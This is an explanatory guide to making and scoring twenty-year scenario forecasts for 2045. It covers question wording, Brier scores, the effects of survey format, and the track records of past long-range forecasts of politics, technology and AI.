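# Forecasting the world of 2045: how to build and judge scenarios under rapid progress in AI and biotechnology

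## What a twenty-year scenario forecast is, and how to fix its question

A twenty-year scenario forecast describes several ways the world could look in about two decades and estimates how likely each one is. Governments, armed forces, companies and research institutes make such forecasts to inform decisions with long-term effects, such as where to build power stations or at what age to pay pensions. A forecast for 2045 also has to allow for possible major changes in artificial intelligence (AI), genetic engineering and, more doubtfully, molecular manufacturing, in which programmable machines would build products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions.

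Strictly, a forecast is a statement about a future outcome that includes a probability or a range. "There is a 30% chance that the world economy in 2045 will be more than three times its 2025 size" is a forecast. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. A scenario set is a group of scenarios built together to cover the main ways the future could differ.

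### Predicting, exploring and prescribing

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts studies of the future by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking.

A forecast answers the question "What will happen?" It suits a user who has to compare odds, such as a pension fund deciding how much to set aside in case its members live to 95.

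Exploratory scenarios address the question "What can happen?" They let a user test a plan against futures whose probability nobody knows well. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, recommends using AI forecasts in the same way, to structure scenarios worth preparing for. But a planner with ten plausible contingencies and money for three still needs rough odds to choose among them.

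A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors think should happen, and it suits the question of how to reach a target. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* collects projects that are mostly of this kind. One is a podcast about a 2045 in which humanity has avoided the climate crisis, major wars and the potential harms of AI. Prescriptive scenarios often use backcasting, which means starting from the target and working back to the present. They can show which steps a good outcome would need, but they are not evidence that anyone will take those steps.

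Börjeson and colleagues point out that one study can contain several kinds of scenario. They also count predictions as scenarios, which early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would have rejected. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, is a story of the near future that is also meant as a forecast, with predictions concrete enough for others to judge years later who was right. Problems arise when readers mistake one kind for another. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study of population and resources, included projections of where the world was heading if nothing profound changed, and Goeminne and Mutombo attribute much of the later distrust of such work to a misreading of what those projections were for. A forecaster can prevent some of this confusion by labelling each scenario as expected, possible or desired.

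### Probabilities and how to score them

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Forecasters usually start from the base rate, which is how often that kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. To forecast a quantity, they give a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Someone whose 80% credible interval for world life expectancy in 2045 runs from 74 to 86 years thinks there is a 20% chance that the true value lies outside that range.

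The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities for yes-or-no events. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero is perfect.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, of which five happen. Ana knows only the base rate, so she gives every event 50%. Each of her forecasts gets a penalty of 0.25, so her score, the average penalty, is also 0.25. Ben knows more, so he gives 80% to five events, of which four happen, and 20% to the other five, of which one happens. Eight of his forecasts get a penalty of 0.04 and two get 0.64, for a total of 1.60 and a score of 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful, and his lower score is better. If he had overconfidently rounded his forecasts to 100% and 0%, his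 two misses would each have had a penalty of 1, and his score would have been 0.20. He would have lost almost half of his advantage over Ana.

A forecast of 2045 is hard to score because its outcomes won't be known for about twenty years. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. A single outcome is also weak evidence about calibration, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Anyone forecasting 2045 therefore needs many questions, including some that resolve earlier.

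### Why 2045, and where AI stands now

The year 2045 is well known largely because Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicted in 2005 that a technological "Singularity" would occur in about that year. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the date and describes the event as a merger of humans with AI, in which nanotechnology connects brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and gives people millions of times their biological computing power. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, traces the date largely to hardware trends, plus a guess that society would be disrupted once hardware was a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts finds it unclear why any particular event should happen at that level. The number might serve as an upper bound, but the advances Kurzweil expects in the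 early 2030s already look disruptive enough.

The better reasons for choosing 2045 are practical. Governments often look about twenty years ahead, as the US National Intelligence Council did in its 2021 report Global Trends 2040. Today's infants will be starting work in 2045, and many power stations that governments approve now will still be running.

As of December 2026, AI does a growing part of the work of improving AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, found in May that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. By the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically,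 and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who report that estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think that an AI that companies would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress.

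### The user and the date

Before estimating anything, a forecaster has to decide who will use the result, because different users need different things from the same future. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, which are easy to run together:

- **Capability:** an AI system that can do a given thing exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** people have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working.
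- **Transformation:** the effects show up at scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

An agency that guards against engineered pathogens has to watch capability, since one dangerous system can matter before anyone sells it, while an education ministry can usually wait for signs of transformation. The delay between the stages can be long. Sector-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster because companies distribute software over the internet; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right if the delay is fifteen years or more.

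Users also want to know what their own choices would change. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. The official needs to compare the chance of the event with and without the policy. A conditional forecast, which predicts one thing on the assumption that another has happened, comes closer to meeting that need.

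The question should also specify either "by 2045" or "in 2045". "By" suits an event that can happen only once, such as the first birth of a child with a particular genetic change, while "in" suits a level that can rise and fall. If world output grew by 15% a year in the 2030s but by 2% in 2045, a forecaster who had not chosen between the two phrases could claim success either way. For volatile quantities, an average over 2041 to 2045 is safer than a single year, which a war or recession might distort.

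### What a loose definition costs

A 2023 survey shows how much a question's wording can change the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answer gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer put the 50% point in 2116. The estimates are out of date, since the survey predates three years of fast progress, but the gap between them is still useful evidence about wording.

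The answers lie 69 years apart, although the two events ought to be close together. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also produced a gap of more than sixty years. The estimates differ much less at the early end, with a 10% chance by 2027 for the tasks and by 2037 for the occupations. The wording mostly changed how long people thought the final stage might take.

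Based on the three stages, Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour requires deployment as well as capability, which would put it later. This explanation can hold only for respondents who disregarded the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", which appears in both of the survey's definitions. Grace and colleagues think some may have done so, and they list other possibilities. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents may have allowed for disruption when dating full automation. Before giving that date, they had also dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to go, which may have made the obstacles vivid. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does. Nobody knows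 how much each of these contributed. Fear of disruption seems the weakest explanation, since a great many respondents would have to expect a severe interruption of science for it to delay the halfway point by seven decades.

The same label can also refer to different events, and a reader who sees only the label would not notice the change. Sarma and colleagues at one point describe high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* human, a definition from an older survey. They then attach to it the results of Grace and colleagues, whose definition is much more demanding: doing every task better and more cheaply than humans.

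Tighter wording would not remove all disagreement. Another survey, of people who volunteered forecasts of AI progress during 2025, used nearly the same definition as Grace and colleagues, but half of its respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that most respondents were early in AI careers. Epoch takes the definition to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises it as covering every *cognitive* task. Wording may therefore account for part of the 17-year gap between 2030 and 2047, though who answered, and when, probably matters more.

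The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a more careful definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI with broadly human-level abilities. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

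| Source | What has to happen | Who answered | Halfway year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| Epoch AI | Nearly the same as the "every task" wording | Volunteers, mostly early in AI careers | 2030 |
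| Forecasting Research Institute | A system on sale beats top-tenth professionals at most non-physical work, within a cost limit | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The forecast in the last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that is easy to overlook. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly half of 80%, or 40%. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be wrong, because these figures make it less likely than not.

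Even with a fixed definition, the forecast can depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents a set of years and asked for the probability by each, and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away (2057, counting from 2023) with fixed years and 17 years away (2040) with fixed probabilities. The same population of experts therefore rated it less likely than not by 2045 in the first format and more likely than not in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and weight them equally. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning the answers into a single curve takes further judgement, because someone has to choose a shape for each person's distribution and a way to combine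 the distributions.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people replied in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they replied in the form "1 in X" with some everyday risks for comparison. Anyone collecting probabilities for a 2045 forecast would do well to use both formats and have people reconcile their own answers.

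### Outcomes that someone can check

In 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, filmed three of its researchers describing the world thirty years later. The World Economic Forum's *The world in 2045, according to Pentagon researchers* reports what they said. One imagined a world "where you could just use your thoughts to control your environment". Brain implants could move prosthetic arms at the time, so the prediction was already true if read generously, but it may still be false in 2045 if it requires millions of people to run their homes by thought. Another researcher expected us not to recognise the materials around us, and it is hard to think of any observation that would settle that.

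Short-range forecasters run into the same difficulty. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, includes predictions for the following year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has a usable one about whether Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Another forecast on the list reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The review graded ten predictions from 2025 and marked five of them "partial". One of the five was that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific discovery from start to finish. Several groups reported discoveries, but people did not broadly agree on their significance. An older forecast, that the chip-equipment maker ASML would reach a market value of $500 billion, was easy to grade because the company stood at about $165 billion.

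A forecast of the whole world can focus largely on a handful of outcomes. The measures below are examples, and each leaves some details for the forecaster to settle in advance.

| Outcome | A measurable version | Still to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Average yearly growth of real world output, 2041–2045 | How to value products that did not exist in 2026 |
| Paid work | Share of people aged 15 and over in paid work in 2045 | Ageing lowers the share even without AI |
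| Length of life | World life expectancy at birth, from death rates in 2045 | A new treatment counts only once it has reduced deaths |
| Spread of frontier AI | Number of states where someone has trained a model within a set margin of the best known one | Secret, copied and stolen models |
| Human government | Share of people whose human officials can overrule and switch off the AI their state relies on | Legal power may outlast real power |

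The number of states able to build frontier AI is a measure of capability, and the other four concern transformation. Human government is the hardest to assess. A parliament that passes whatever its AI systems draft keeps all its formal powers, so no official statistic will show that anything has changed. The forecaster therefore has to name a panel of judges and give them written criteria.

Using a panel to resolve a question has its own problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves when more than half of its panellists agree that AGI exists, which is workable but measures opinion. The same post sets the threshold at the 90th percentile in the main text but at "top human performance", a higher bar, in a footnote, so panellists could disagree in good faith about which to apply. In an earlier round, the institute asked people to estimate what percentage of panellists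 would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. It then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of that scenario. *A major flaw* correctly objects that these are different quantities. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", the chance of "rapid" winning the vote would be zero.

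Sarma and colleagues observe that prediction markets need criteria narrow enough to verify, and that narrow criteria are easier to meet. The markets' dates for AGI are therefore probably too early for anyone who means something broader by the term. The best defence is to ask several narrow questions about each broad concern.

### A bad question, repaired

"Will AI have taken most people's jobs by 2045?" sounds like the sort of thing a forecast should answer. But "taken" hides a claim about causes, "most people" could mean most of today's workers or most adults alive in 2045, and a job that survives with half the hours and a quarter of the pay fits neither yes nor no. Here is a version that someone could resolve:

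> What percentage of the world's population aged 15 and over will be in paid work in 2045, according to the first estimate the International Labour Organization issues after 1 January 2047? Give a median, an 80% credible interval and the probability that the figure will be less than half its 2025 value. If the organisation no longer issues the estimate, three labour economists named in advance will make one from national surveys.

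This question covers only transformation. A second question, about capability, could use the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, with a single threshold and the date 31 December 2045. A third, about deployment, could cover the share of firms that report using AI for most of their non-physical work.

Conditional forecasts can replace the word "taken". The forecaster estimates the share of people in paid work twice, first assuming that AGI arrives before 2035 and then assuming that it has not arrived by 2045. If the answers are 35% and 54%, the forecaster expects the share to be 19 percentage points lower if AGI arrives early. Other forecasters can dispute that number, but it is only a rough guide to what AI would cause, because a world that gets AGI early would probably differ in other ways too, such as in wealth and politics.

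## How accurate forecasts ten to thirty years ahead have been

Forecasts of 2045 can't be scored yet, but many older forecasts that looked about as far ahead can be. On a few slow-changing political questions, forecasters clearly beat simple rules even after 25 years. On technology, graders have judged from 3% to 76% of predictions correct, and much of that range comes from differences in how they graded.

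### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But Tetlock had himself collected some long-range forecasts that could not yet be scored. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked small groups of experts for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the forecasts with what happened.

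Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a boundary between two states would move. Participants counted as specialists if the topic was a large part of their career or, in 1997, if they had written about it. There were 15 nuclear specialists across the two years and nine border specialists. The rest served as well-educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

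Three of the candidates became nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including the break-up of Sudan. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better). The "No change" score is what a forecaster would get by answering 0% to every question.

| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: generalists | Nuclear: no change | Borders: specialists | Borders: generalists | Borders: no change |
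|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Most of these events are rare, so a forecast of no change has a lower error than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%, though only narrowly for borders at 25 years. The "no change" columns are therefore the fair comparison. At five years the nuclear specialists only matched the no-change forecast, but at 25 years their error was less than half as large. They had given an average probability of 72% to the 25-year nuclear declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists had given 52% and 13%. When the specialists gave a declaration a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

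Border specialists had no such advantage. They assigned an average probability of 37% to the 25-year border changes that happened, slightly less than the generalists' 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the science behind the two topics differs. Building a bomb has engineering requirements that an expert can check, and the expert can also learn a lot by asking whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it. Nobody has an equally good list of questions for secession. So before giving specialists extra weight in a forecast of 2045, it is worth asking whether they can name the few factors that drive the outcome.

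Accuracy also fell faster for questions about borders, where the average Brier score rose by about 0.005 a year, than for nuclear questions, where it rose by about 0.002. Averaging several people's forecasts helped most at 25 years, where random errors were probably a larger part of the disagreement. Averaging is also one of the easiest ways to improve forecasts for 2045.

Participants were worse at adding up risk over time. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. The same calculation is useful for any sudden event before 2045, such as a war between great powers. A 2% risk in each of the 19 years from 2027 to 2045 comes to 1 − 0.98¹⁹, or 32%. A forecaster who thinks 32% is too high needs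 a lower yearly figure or a reason to expect the risk to fall.

These results may not extend to 2045. Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that forecasters could reasonably hope to answer, so they chose variables that change in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. They call their questions a deliberately biased sample. They also had very few events to score. The five nuclear declarations in the 25-year scores come from only three countries, two of which both groups had forecast. The scores depend partly on chance, too. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. If that had happened before 2007, the specialists would have had the worse scores.

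The study therefore supports putting some trust in specialists' forecasts of which states will have nuclear weapons in 2045, and in cautious forecasts of borders. It offers no evidence about variables that are changing quickly, as AI is now. Tetlock and colleagues also expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change becomes unstable. Borders may no longer change slowly if AI upsets the military balance in the 2030s, so forecasters should widen their estimates for any scenario in which AI does so.

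### Why most old forecasts teach so little

Few other studies of long-range forecasts include probabilities that can be scored. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the existing studies for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts ten or more years ahead. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from the studies.

Many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 said a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this true in several different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check, because the relevant statistics conflict or nobody publishes them any more. A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over had both problems,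 because the two available sources differed substantially and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts lack probabilities, so a grader can count how many came true but can't judge their calibration. Words like "likely" are a poor substitute for probabilities because people use them for very different levels of confidence.

The choice of which predictions to count can also distort the record. Muehlhauser notes that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few old predictions that look prescient, while writers who think it doesn't list a few embarrassing ones. Even a complete set of predictions may make a forecaster look more skilled than they are if the questions were easy. On PredictionBook, a public website where hobbyists record their predictions, forecasts with more than five years to run have an average Brier score of 0.140, better than the 0.162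 for forecasts with less than a year to run. This is probably because people asked easier questions about the distant future.

The remedy is to compare the forecasts with a baseline, which is a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" applied to the same questions. Hardly any of the old studies allow this comparison. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since even the most prominent exercises seem to have had no plan to check the results. He paid the team that did one of the more transparent studies to do a follow-up on long-range forecasts, and found the follow-up hard to learn from too.

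His review came out before Tetlock's 25-year results, which avoid several of these problems, but his complaints still apply to most of the evidence on technology. Anyone publishing a forecast of 2045 can spare future graders these problems by recording, next to each probability, what a simple rule would have predicted and which statistic graders should use to judge the outcome.

### Technology forecasts that have come due

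The most favourable result comes from a US Army Research Laboratory study. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit where it partly did. The average score was 0.76.

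Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that hit targets in direct view scored lowest, at 0.50. That score is a little unfair to the field, because the category's nine statements include two contradictory pairs, so at most seven could have been right. One source said that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another said they would not, and sources disagreed in a similar way about electromagnetic guns.

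The overall score of 0.76 is probably too high to use as a guide to 2045. A technology counted if any developed country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, so the score measures capability and is a poor measure of deployment. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "X may be available if research goes well" to "X will be available", so it is impossible to tell whether the forecasters were overconfident. And the study didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted. Kott and Perconti consider such misses as serious as false predictions, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it never thought of. Scenarios for 2045 have the same weakness if they include only technologies that people already discuss, so they should leave some probability for developments they don't include.

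An older assessment found the same gap between information and other technologies. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes it as one of the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. In 2002, R. E. Albright judged about 45% of the book's technology forecasts accurate. The figure was about 80% for computers and communications and below about 50% for every other field. Albright's explanation was that computing already had a steady trend of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which a forecaster could extend.

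Kott and Perconti are more cautious and say the reasons are far from obvious. Still, two studies of different periods found the same pattern, so a forecaster can give more weight to a long-running trend in computing or sensing than to a prediction about a new kind of vehicle, weapon or factory. For the physical technologies, it makes sense to ask what has to be built and tested first, and how long similar things took.

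Whether Kahn and Wiener did well depends on how sure they were. Muehlhauser reads them as being 90–95% confident, which would make them grossly overconfident. Someone who gives 90% to every prediction and is right 45% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for giving 50% to every prediction. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, thinks this confuses being bad at judging your own certainty with being unable to make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true.

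Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test forecasters who hadn't been chosen because they were right. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions about technology and its effects, and hired contractors to help score them. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The last column is recalculated from Arb's counts.

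| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but he wrongly expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about the common cold, writing in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure and in another that we would have conquered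 it.

Arb also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time. On the difficult ones, leaving out ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 48% of the time and Clarke 58%, while Heinlein got one right and 16 wrong. Karnofsky calls the group mediocre, but not hopeless. This seems fair for Asimov and Clarke, since blind guessing would not get half of a list of detailed, unobvious predictions right. The results also suggest that if a thoughtful generalist makes a specific prediction about the technology of 2045 and gives no probability, a reasonable rough estimate of its chance of being right is between a third and a half.

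### Why graders disagree

Gradings of Ray Kurzweil's predictions differ widely. Kurzweil puts his accuracy at 86%. His supporters reach that figure by counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12, which were off by a year or two, as essentially correct. One supporter cited a list on Wikipedia to back up the figure, but in a strict grading of 59 predictions from that list, four were correct, or 7%.

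Two other gradings, by volunteers judging predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, fall in between. For the predictions about 2009, Karnofsky reports about as many "true or weakly true" verdicts as "false or weakly false" ones. For those about 2019, false verdicts outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, and 52% of all verdicts were outright "false". The two groups of graders were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is some evidence that looking ten years further ahead made the predictions less accurate.

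Several choices separate the lenient results from the harsh ones:

- **What counts as a prediction.** Arb scored as correct a passage in which one of the writers merely asked whether computers would make sport too predictable. A strict grader would leave it out, because no outcome could have made it false.
- **Near misses.** Among Asimov's predictions about technology that were both difficult and clearly dated, five were right, one was wrong and four were ambiguous or near misses. His success rate is 83% without the last group and 50% with it.
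- **How to combine opinions.** About 12% of all the individual verdicts on Kurzweil's 2019 predictions were "true". But if one averages the verdicts on each prediction first, only three of the 105 predictions come out closest to "true".
- **Dates.** Some graders forgive a prediction that comes true late, and others don't.

The largest gap between two academic studies is probably due to how they treated dates. A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, as summarised by Kott and Perconti, found that 14% of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with 76% in Kott and Perconti's own Army study. Fye's group allowed the predicted year to be wrong by at most 30% of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 2000 about 2020 would succeed only if the event came between 2014 and 2026. The Army study accepted any date up to 2020, so a technology that arrived ten years early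 still counted as a success.

These results suggest that people are better at predicting which technologies will exist than when they will arrive. A forecaster can allow for this by giving a range of years for each technology and working out how much of that range falls before 2045. Someone who thinks a technology will most likely arrive in 2042, and writes a scenario in which it certainly exists by 2045, ignores close to half of the possible outcomes, those in which it arrives later.

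None of these scores fully accounts for how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil's correct predictions in the strict grading were mostly dull ones, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, while his misses included the bold claims that made him famous. In the same grading, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. Steve Yegge, a programmer forecasting his own industry, got about 50%. The grader's explanation was that Yegge knew his subject deeply, while the others applied one big idea to everything. That may well be true, but the grader had picked Yegge because he remembered him as having a good record, and most of Yegge's forecasts looked only five to ten years ahead.

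Karnofsky argues that today's forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than Asimov's because forecasters have since surveyed experts, weighed objections and practised giving probabilities. He discloses that his own organisation produced some of these forecasts. The extra effort should help, but only if it goes into the inputs that most affect the result. In one of the models he relied on, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 ranged from 34% to 88%, depending largely on how much cheaper computing would become. If the estimate of that price fall is a guess, so is the resulting probability. Anyone judging a detailed forecast of 2045 should find the one or two inputs that change the answer most and check the evidence for them.

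### Too early or too late

Knowing which direction forecasts tend to err in would be more useful than knowing how often they are right, because forecasters could correct for the bias. However, the evidence on the direction is conflicting.

Bold forecasts have usually expected change too soon. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how the American historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal output had been doubling regularly, and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. By 1909 he had extended it to human thought, and he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so the overall trend continues. That requires each replacement to arrive on time, which past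 growth doesn't guarantee. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, which it is still far from doing.

Ordinary forecasters show a milder version of the same error. On PredictionBook, most questions are about whether some event will happen, and over long horizons the events happened less often than people had predicted. A vivid event is easy to imagine, and twenty years feels like plenty of time for it. One way to check for this error is to estimate the chance that the event will not have happened by 2045.

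Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Experts and non-experts alike most often placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. The predictions also looked much like older ones whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular theory that people place AI just before the end of their own lives. Forecasters may favour a date about twenty years ahead because it is near enough to be exciting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it.

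The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years is a reason to be suspicious of any AI date around 2045, which is now 19 years away. The 2047 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers also fits this pattern, since it was 24 years away when they gave it. A useful test is to ask what date the forecaster would have given ten years ago and what evidence has changed it since. The pattern does not show that AI is still twenty years away, and it can't explain why many informed people now expect AI to outperform the best human researchers within a year or two.

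Recent AI forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

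These misses do not show that every forecast of AI in 2045 is too cautious, because they cover only eighteen months and the questions overlap. If AI progress is faster than expected, forecasts of test scores, revenue and usage will all be too low, so a dozen misses may amount to only one or two independent errors. Still, the revenue figure shows that people underestimated deployment as well as capability. General forecasting skill evidently did not prevent the superforecasters from making these errors, perhaps because they usually start from past rates of change, which works badly when the rate is rising.

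In 2021 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued in *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* that good predictions come from extending trends that have already begun. He pointed out that mobile phones and the internet existed in 1992, and that someone who extended those trends would have foreseen much of the world of 2021. For 2050 he predicted that a few large companies would run AI systems that help people write and manage their calendars, that automation would affect programmers and lawyers before plumbers, and that AI would flood the arts with its output. Much of this had happened by 2026, 24 years ahead of his date. He used the same method to predict a growing city on Mars by 2050, but no one had been to Mars by 2026.

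A forecaster should therefore correct forecasts about AI separately from forecasts about physical technologies. Todd's results are a reason to move superforecasters' AI dates earlier and those of AI company heads slightly later. They are not a reason to expect a Mars settlement or a cure for ageing sooner. Both depend partly on AI, but they also require people to build rockets and run clinical trials, and forecasters have a poor record of predicting that kind of work.

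## Projecting population, output and technology costs over twenty years

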